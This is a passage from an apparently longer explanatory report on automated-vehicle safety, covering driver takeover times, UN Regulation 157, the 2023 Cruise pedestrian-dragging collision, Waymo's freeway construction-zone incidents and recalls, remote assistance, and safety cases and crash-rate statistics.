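Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the 520 mean times in these studies was 2.72 seconds, but the individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same studies show what makes drivers faster or slower:

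| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The first row matters at least as much as the phone. Drivers who have more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their posture, so a quick takeover may only mean that the situation was urgent.

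This largely explains why Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found much longer times. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over in ordinary motorway traffic, with no hazard ahead. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Drivers reading a newspaper responded more slowly, and their times varied more. By contrast, more than half of the conditions in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined were highly urgent.

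These times also do not measure how long the driver takes to understand the scene. A startled driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know whether there is a car in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which short warnings produced fast but dangerous responses, with severe braking or steering. Eriksson warns that even seven seconds' notice can lead to swerving or harsh braking in a handover that need not be stressful. Drivers who have more time take longer to respond but perform better. Liang (2025) credits the meta-analysis with both findings, but it measured only the time. The finding about performance comes from an earlier review of eleven studies.

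An average is a poor basis for a safety limit, as the people who assessed the safety of TCAS learned from pilots' response rates. Suppose 100 drivers each need 3 seconds to take over, while in a second group 95 drivers need 2.5 seconds and five need 12.5. Both groups average 3 seconds, but if the limit is ten seconds, everyone in the first group takes over in time and five drivers in the second do not. Published averages may also leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to record.

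Zhang and colleagues therefore do not recommend a safe takeover time. They note that crashes may come from cases more extreme than the slowest one in 100,000 takeovers, such as when a driver has fallen asleep. Showing that fewer than one takeover in 100,000 exceeds ten seconds would require about 300,000 observations, by the same calculation as for flight tests of ACAS X. Almost all existing studies also used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because nobody can get hurt.

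### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep their lane while the driver looks away. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026, says that such a system, while active, performs the driving task instead of the driver.

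When the car needs the driver back, the regulation prescribes these steps:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. It keeps driving.
2. After no more than 4 seconds, it escalates the warning, which must now include vibration unless the car is standing still.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts its fallback, called a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

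At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres as it brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, a car at this speed must therefore make the request at least 524 metres ahead so that it can stop before it gets there. If its maker wants approval for speeds above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes during the fallback, so that it can reach a hard shoulder instead of stopping in fast traffic.

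The ten seconds do not apply when a collision is imminent. The car must then brake without waiting for the driver, using its full braking capacity if necessary. Uber, by contrast, designed its test car to leave such emergencies to the operator.

One of the two parts of driver monitoring under the regulation is a check, throughout the journey, that the driver is *available*, meaning able to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver and requests a takeover after at most another 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after the last sign, 55 seconds could pass before the fallback begins. That would be far too long for a Level 2 system, but it is easier to defend when the car can handle the traffic in the meantime.

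At the handover, the car checks that the driver is attentive, which it may infer from a gaze at the road or mirrors, or from head movement. Taking the wheel in response to a request is not enough without this check. But a driver can also end automated driving by holding the wheel and braking harder than the car is braking, as a startled driver might, and the regulation sets no explicit gaze condition for that case.

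### Whether ten seconds is enough

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time, even in situations of low urgency, for which Zhang and colleagues report an average of 3.95 seconds. The slowest driver in the Southampton experiment took 25.7 seconds, but had no reason to hurry and would probably have responded faster to the regulation's escalating alarm.

The limit does not have to suit every driver, because if a driver responds too slowly, the car makes a controlled stop rather than crashing, and the driver can still take over during the stop. But a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, so manufacturers have to show that this happens rarely and that the car stops in the safest place it can reach.

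The regulation gives less protection against a driver who takes over too early. Someone who looks up from a film, faces the road and grips the wheel after three seconds may pass the attentiveness check with little idea of the surrounding traffic. Automated driving then ends, so the remaining seven seconds do not help. The car's own displays must stop showing films when the request begins, but this rule does not cover a handheld phone, which slows takeovers considerably. Earlier reviewers, who each drew on between 11 and 17 studies, suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, or that ten is adequate. The time needed varied with the traffic and the driver's state.

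The regulation also makes an exception for severe failures, such as a loss of power or braking. The car may then start its fallback immediately and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. A safety case that relies on the full ten seconds has to show that such failures are very rare.

### The careful driver as a pass mark

The regulation also uses a model of a human driver to judge the car. For some situations it sets a precise test. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

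$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed. The first term is the time margin needed to lose that speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. The clock starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react from the first visible movement would need a gap of about 16 metres, and would hit the other vehicle if the gap were only 12 metres. The test therefore sets a higher standard than an ordinary driver's performance.

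For situations without a specific test, the car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation offers two computer models of such a driver as guidance. Engineers simulate a dangerous situation with the model driving. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too. One model does nothing until the danger passes a threshold and then brakes fully, so it leaves out defensive driving, such as slowing when a nearby car starts to drift. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently before the danger becomes acute.

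Neither model is a neutral description of a careful driver. Researchers applied both to 38 near-crashes recorded in everyday driving, in which another vehicle had cut in, and one model generally braked later than the real drivers had. Using a model that brakes late as the benchmark can excuse an automated car for a crash that a person would have avoided. The comparison somewhat favors the real drivers, though, because a set of near-crashes leaves out drivers who reacted too late and crashed.

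The model driver is also attentive from the start. Such a driver is a reasonable standard for the software but does not represent a person who has just looked up from a film. A car can therefore pass this test and still hand control to someone who would fail it.

### What a supervisor adds

The Tempe crash is the best argument for supervision, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented it. Developers need a way to find their software's mistakes on real roads, and a person can recognise situations that the software's designers did not foresee.

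The benefit of a driver's supervision can shrink as the software improves, because the driver may grow complacent. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours and the driver misses one in 20. A mistake then goes uncorrected every 2,000 hours on average. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable and the driver stays equally alert, the average rises to 20,000 hours. If the driver grows complacent and misses half of the mistakes, it falls back to 2,000 hours. A good record with an early version and alert drivers is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a later version, and assurers have to measure the driver's performance again when the software changes.

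Even the complacent driver in this example halves the number of uncorrected mistakes, so a supervisor is better than none if nothing else changes. But Uber relied on the operator when it suppressed braking and switched off Volvo's system, which left the car with less protection in an emergency than the standard model.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with changes to the software and to operators' working conditions. It let the software brake to reduce the severity of a crash and gradually removed the one-second pause. It also put a second operator back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed these measures as a first step. The camera would probably have detected the operator's phone use in Tempe, but it cannot detect when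 an operator is facing the road but thinking about something else.

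## Driverless taxis at emergency scenes and roadworks

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to correct its mistakes, and it constantly meets people who know little about how it works. Pilots can practise responding to TCAS commands in a simulator, and a supervising driver can learn what the car's warnings mean, but a taxi company cannot select, train or monitor the pedestrians, firefighters and road workers its cars encounter.

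A police officer directing traffic at a junction may improvise, holding up a palm to one lane, waving a torch at another and expecting drivers to work out the rest. A human driver who is unsure can open the window and ask. People also adapt to how driverless cars behave. An officer who finds that the cars ignore hand signals may start blocking them with a patrol car, and a pedestrian who finds that they always stop may step into the road less carefully.

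### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of a driverless taxi and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent, with this timeline:

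| Seconds from the taxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph. The taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane. |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again, with the woman underneath. |
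| 5.8 | The software detects a fault and orders an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

The software had detected the woman 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, and it tracked her correctly until the Nissan struck her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But it only checked whether either path would cross the taxi's own, not whether such a collision could put someone in the taxi's lane. Modelling each road user's response separately misses this kind of event.

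Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her if the software had braked at least 0.78 seconds before contact. Yet Exponent also concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline, in which the last moment to brake came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact. The redacted parts of the report may explain the discrepancy.

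The conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing. Exponent assumes that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the fastest drivers would have braked in time. It counts even these drivers as too late, because it adds the braking time to the reaction time instead of comparing distances, as the NTSB appears to have done for the Tempe crash.

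The taxi then responded much worse than a careful driver would have. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate a collision detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and classified the collision as a side impact. Its fallback after a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane, rather than make an emergency stop as it would have after a frontal impact.

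The taxi was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place and the taxi drove on.

The taxi's systems had other evidence that something was wrong. The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel ran over the woman, and a side camera showed her lower legs the whole time. The traction control reacted as her body resisted the car's movement. The taxi finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car, and it never identified that a person was underneath. Exponent notes that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

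### When pulling over is the wrong fallback

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Under Cruise's plans for technical faults, a car with a moderate fault likewise pulled over, and only a car that had lost its main driving system stopped in its lane.

However, a car that has just hit a person should move only if it is very unlikely that the person is underneath or caught on it. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is, $D$ the harm from dragging them and $H$ the expected harm from blocking the lane. Moving is then better only if

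$$p < \frac{H}{D}$$

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a slow city street, the software should move the car only if it estimates at least a 99.9% probability that nobody is there. A stopped car is far more dangerous on a freeway. If $H$, the harm from blocking the road, is 50 times as large there, a 95% probability is enough. The right fallback depends on the operating conditions, so developers cannot simply reuse a freeway fallback in a safety case for city streets.

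Cruise's software also based its choice of fallback on the sensor data that the collision had made least reliable. A safer design would keep the car stopped after any contact with a person until a separate check, such as a remote worker looking through the cameras, confirmed that it was safe to move.

Three weeks after the collision, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead. Smith (2024), in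 *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, so this finding deserves some caution.

### Driverless cars in the way of emergency crews

When a driverless taxi's software cannot interpret a scene, the standard fallback is to stop. At an emergency scene, this can cause harm even if the taxi hits no one, because the stopped taxi may block an ambulance.

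The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of failures over several months in a public letter to developers on 8 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency said that such scenes are not rare edge cases and called the failure a "functional insufficiency", which means that the system is not good enough for its task even when nothing is broken.

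In its letter, NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately. It said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions and would keep using its enforcement powers. But it did not ask for written answers or set a performance standard for the cars. It also did not name companies or count incidents, so the letter does not show whether driverless cars obstruct crews more often than human drivers do. The most visible response from a developer since then is a November recall, which deals only with situations where police officers direct traffic by hand.

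Texas has also introduced new regulations after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A fire chief can use a response plan to find out whom to call about a stalled taxi, but regulators also need test results as evidence that the taxi will recognise a fire hose.

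Crash statistics are a poor measure of how much driverless taxis obstruct emergency services. A taxi that delays an ambulance by two minutes does not appear in them, even if the patient dies. To measure obstruction, companies would have to record how often their cars enter emergency scenes and how long they block them.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Roadworks pose a similar problem because cones and workers override the road markings and the map. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and had to suspend them twice within about a year.

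The first reported incidents were in Phoenix, where, according to Quartz (2026), one car failed to respond correctly to a construction closure on 11 April and five more failed to on 19 April. In May, SFist (2026) reported a Bay Area passenger's account of a taxi that drove through cones and sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. The passenger, who had no more control over the car than a bystander, described feeling "utterly helpless".

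Waymo paused freeway rides that month and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The recall was a software update, so the vehicles did not have to go to a workshop. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* attributes the incidents in the Bay Area to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone properly or putting avoidance of another hazard first. Engineers can test recognition by placing cones and signs in many arrangements. To test the priorities, they also have to add a second hazard, such as a truck that drifts towards the car, and check that the car brakes instead of moving into the closed lane.

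According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. The cars later returned to the freeways, but the problem came back. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the taxi to make it slow down.

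On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that they posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while its taxis continued on city streets. Potter reports that it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

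Waymo said that no collisions or injuries occurred on Route 101, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety, because a few dozen incidents could end without injury even if road workers faced a serious risk. The incidents also do not look isolated. Five happened on one day in April and three at one closure in November, and such clusters are likely when every car runs the same software. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes does not rule out a serious risk to road workers either, because it averages over all the company's driving.

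On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where a person directs traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the company's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) attributes the freeway recall to 11 entries into closed lanes. The fix for closed lanes was not ready at the end of November, but Waymo had reportedly already installed the update for manual traffic control (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

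### What remote staff can do

Driverless taxis still depend on people, who sit in an office and help when the software is uncertain. A typical request works like this:

1. The taxi meets something its software cannot resolve, such as cones across its lane, and slows down or stops.
2. It sends camera images and a question, for example whether the lane is closed.
3. A remote worker looks at the images and answers, or suggests a path.
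4. The taxi's software checks the answer against its own sensors and does the driving.

The remote worker usually does not steer or brake, partly because of the delay. Suppose the images take 0.2 seconds to arrive, the worker needs 5 seconds to understand them and the reply takes another 0.2 seconds. In those 5.4 seconds, a taxi covers about 60 metres at 25 mph and about 157 metres at 65 mph. Remote assistance therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision. It works best when the taxi can safely stand still, which it often cannot do on a freeway.

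The Cruise taxi moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact, without waiting for human input. An employee's notes of later interviews, which Cruise published as part of Quinn Emanuel's report, suggest that one remote worker had seen and heard the impact and that another saw the taxi already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts. If they are correct, the remote workers interpreted the collision more accurately than the software did but had no time to act.

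Remote workers also start with less context than a driver who has been sitting in the car. US Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after finding that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely. California has since introduced its own standards for remote workers.

Driverless taxis can also run into trouble when many need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across large parts of the city, and Waymo taxis came to a standstill at junctions. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this, and requests came in faster than staff could answer.

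A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Let 600 taxis share 20 remote workers who each need 20 seconds per question, so that together they answer 60 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, a taxi asks once per hour of driving. That makes ten questions a minute, and hardly any taxi has to wait. During the power cut, each taxi asks after every 4 minutes of driving, and the workers cannot keep up. With $N$ taxis, $\mu$ answers per minute and $Z$ minutes of driving between questions, the average wait is

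$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - Z = \frac{600}{60} - 4 = 6 \text{ minutes}$$

At any moment, 360 of the 600 taxis are standing still, some of them in junctions that fire engines need. Preventing the backlog would take more than twice as many workers, most of whom would have little to do on other days. Alternatively, engineers can reduce the number of questions by making the software reliable enough to handle unlit traffic signals without help. Either way, the safety case has to cover the worst hour as well as an average day.

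### Remedies and how to test them

Better recognition of hand signals would help immediately, since officers already use them. Rivers reports that Waymo's taxis had failed to *stay* stopped for the police. An officer may raise a palm once, then turn to other traffic and expect the first car to stay where it is. Tests should therefore last several minutes and include an officer who turns away, holds traffic at a green light, and works at night in gloves.

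They should also include people with no authority. The woman in San Francisco was waving, possibly at oncoming traffic, just before the Nissan hit her. Anyone could misdirect a car that obeys everyone who waves, but a car that obeys only people in uniform would ignore a passer-by trying to warn it of a crash. A reasonable compromise would be for the car to stop for anybody but break a traffic rule only when an official directs it to.

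Digital warnings of closures would turn part of this problem into an interaction between machines. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes such a scheme, in which local emergency officials can declare a temporary "do not enter" zone. Driverless cars must stay out, and any already inside must leave. A company that breaks the rule may lose its permit.

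The car's response model becomes much simpler, since the car has to obey a message to leave instead of interpreting flares and smoke. Officials can test this with unannounced drills that measure the time between the message and the last car's exit. Testers should also cut the data connection to some cars and check that departing cars do not drive over hoses.

But someone first has to declare the zone and draw it correctly. If that takes three minutes, a taxi at 25 mph can reach the scene from 2 kilometres away before any warning goes out. At roadworks, a crew may move its cones without updating the digital closure. Cones and patrol cars that broadcast their own positions would shorten the delay, and a taxi that detects that it is in a closed lane could warn the rest of the fleet. The taxis would still need to recognise a scene that nobody has reported.

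Staged emergency scenes on a closed track, with real fire engines, smoke, hoses and crews, can test that ability. The developer should not know the scenes in advance, because software trained on one arrangement of fire engines may fail on another, as the program trained on Toronto's pedestrians did elsewhere. Fire departments could design new scenes for each software version and record whether the car hits anything and how long it gets in the way.

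The last resort is a manual override that lets a firefighter move a stalled taxi. The firefighter then becomes an operator and needs training, and a city with several taxi companies would need the same control on every taxi. A fair test would time firefighters who have never seen the vehicle as they use the override in gloves and in the dark. It should also check that strangers cannot use the override to steal or misdirect a taxi. The procedure has to include looking under the vehicle before anyone moves it.

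## Approving driverless cars: safety cases, crash statistics and law

Staged emergency scenes test only a small part of what a driverless car does. In Europe, a public authority decides whether the cars are safe enough overall before they go on the road, while in the United States federal law leaves most of that decision to the manufacturer. No single test can represent city traffic, so the decision is increasingly based on a safety case. Crash statistics can show whether the safety case was right, but only after the cars have driven many miles.

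### A safety case for one claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but this structure comes from older safety engineering and also suits cars.

Suppose a company wants to show that its car yields safely to pedestrians at crossings. "Safely" is too vague to test, so its engineers claim instead that on lit city streets without snow, at up to 45 km/h, the car never hits a pedestrian at a marked crossing or forces one to jump back. They then divide this claim into sub-claims. The figures in this example are invented.

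| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects anyone on or beside the crossing from 40 metres away. | Recordings of 3 million approaches, with a second set of sensors as a check | The recordings include enough children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes. |
| It slows for anyone who might step out. | Simulations, and road tests with a safety driver | People at the kerb behave as they did in the recordings. |
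| It can stop before the crossing. | Brake tests that show a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² | Nobody enters the car's path faster than 1.5 m/s. |
| It stays stopped until the pedestrian is clear. | Staged crossings by people who walk slowly, drop things or turn back | The staged crossings cover the ways people really delay. |
| It slows or stops if a sensor fails. | Tests in which engineers disable each sensor in turn | Two sensors rarely fail together. |

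According to the argument, a car with all five properties cannot hit a pedestrian at a crossing. This is true only if the sub-claims cover every way such a collision could happen. They do not cover a pedestrian whom another car throws into the lane, as happened in the Cruise collision.

The amount of evidence matters too. If the car made 3,000 approaches without missing a pedestrian, the company could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. But a fleet of 4,000 cars that each meet pedestrians at 50 crossings a day has 200,000 encounters daily, and at that rate it would miss 200 pedestrians a day. Three million approaches without a miss would lower the limit to one missed pedestrian every five days, provided they are a fair sample of what the fleet will meet.

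A reviewer could defeat the claim by attacking the assumption about walking speed. Imagine a van standing just before the crossing, and a pedestrian who comes out from behind it 2 metres from the car's path. At speed $u$, the pedestrian reaches the path after $t = 2/u$ seconds. A car that would arrive at the same moment is $vt$ metres away. With reaction time $\tau$ and braking rate $b$, it can stop in time only if

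$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le vt, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v \le 2b\,(t - \tau)$$

A person walking at 1.5 m/s leaves the car 1.33 seconds, so it can travel at up to 12.4 m/s (45 km/h), which is just fast enough to satisfy the claim. A child running at 3 m/s leaves it 0.67 seconds, and the highest safe speed falls to 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). Footage of one child running out from behind a van is therefore enough to disprove the claim as it stands.

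The company can program the car to slow to 16 km/h beside anything that could hide a child. It can also exclude streets near schools from the operating conditions, or weaken the claim and argue that such cases are very rare. Slowing for every parked van would be safest for the child, but it would make the taxi very slow and might tempt drivers behind it to overtake at the crossing.

Assumptions can also fail after approval. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitors that reopen a claim when operating data contradict one of its assumptions. In this example, the cars would record how fast people enter crossings, and a single person running into one would reopen the third sub-claim. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence for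 those no longer valid. So far the researchers have applied only the design stage, to a robot that inspects a nuclear store, so the monitoring has not yet been shown to work in traffic.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. It requires a company to support every claim with an argument and evidence, but sets no minimum mileage or pass mark on a test track. The company must also work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and give a reason for anything it leaves out. For the crossing, working through these lists should lead engineers to consider wheelchair users, children and people who ignore the signals before an accident happens.

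Someone independent of the developers then has to assess the safety case. The company must also keep measuring how the cars perform and update the safety case if the results show that an assumption is wrong.

Engineers call these measurements safety performance indicators. Good ones give a warning before anyone gets hurt. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission test of such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the time left before a collision scored 0.83. These results are promising for following another car, but measuring the risk to a pedestrian at a kerb would probably require different indicators.

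The standard's weakness is that a company can follow it thoroughly and still rely on a wrong number. An assessor who also thinks 1.5 m/s is a reasonable walking speed will approve the crossing argument.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Crash statistics don't depend on anyone having thought of the running child. Their drawback is the distance needed to collect them.

If a fleet has a fatality rate of $r$ per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $(1-r)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-rn}$. That chance falls to 5% when

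$$rn = \ln 20 \approx 3$$

After $n$ miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$ deaths per mile. This is the "rule of three", which also gave the limits for the pedestrian detector.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive

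$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. In 2016 this seemed hopelessly far. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Quartz (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week and will have passed 275 million in July.

Waymo has not passed RAND's test, which allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. The taxi was not to blame, but the crash still counts because national fatality rates also include crashes involving drivers who were not at fault. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

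The test also works poorly for a fleet that is only moderately safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human fatality rate would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail.

Less severe outcomes are far more common, so a fleet can produce evidence about them much sooner. The first three rates below are from Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities, and the last is RAND's national figure.

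| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Distance without an event that shows a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million miles |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 0.34 | 9 million miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million miles |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million miles |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because it counts deaths while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. The choice of unit can make a large difference. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a taxi fleet's crashed vehicles with the national crash rate makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

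### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published rates imply about 182 such crashes, where the benchmark predicts 1,023. These are some of the results behind that figure:

| Type of crash | Benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
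| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The comparison works like this:

1. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault.
2. For human drivers, it takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways.
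3. It raises the human injury rate because, by NHTSA's estimate, 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

The reduction would still be about 74% without the third step, which makes human drivers look worse. The choice of location matters more. San Francisco's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Phoenix's is 1.95, although Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles and more than half of the predicted crashes, so an error in its benchmark would noticeably change the total. Even the smallest reduction in any city, in Los Angeles, is 65%.

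Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the crash type in which it improves least on human drivers. The published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was in front. If it usually was, much of the remaining risk comes from people who fail to anticipate when a driverless car will stop, and better detection of pedestrians would not reduce that risk.

Critics have raised several objections to the comparison, two of which have fairly convincing answers. One is that taxis sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag goes off are also down by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Another is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. The insurer Swiss Re, in a study with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for recent models only, and found 90% fewer claims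 for bodily injury.

The objection that the average driver is too low a standard is harder to answer. The benchmark includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose that such drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause half of the injury crashes. Careful drivers would then have 56% of the average crash rate, and Waymo's rate would be 68% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. Waymo says it cannot calculate a real figure because nobody knows how many miles unimpaired drivers cover. Before release, it does compare its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulations. In one such study, which reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

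The clearest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than for human drivers. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both results can be true because the institute also counted less serious crashes, and its data end before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public.

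### What the crash record leaves out

The 82% applies only to city streets. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes, because it has driven too little on them. None of its cities gets much snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for time of day. Quartz reports that analysts have also pointed to the taxis' reliance on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

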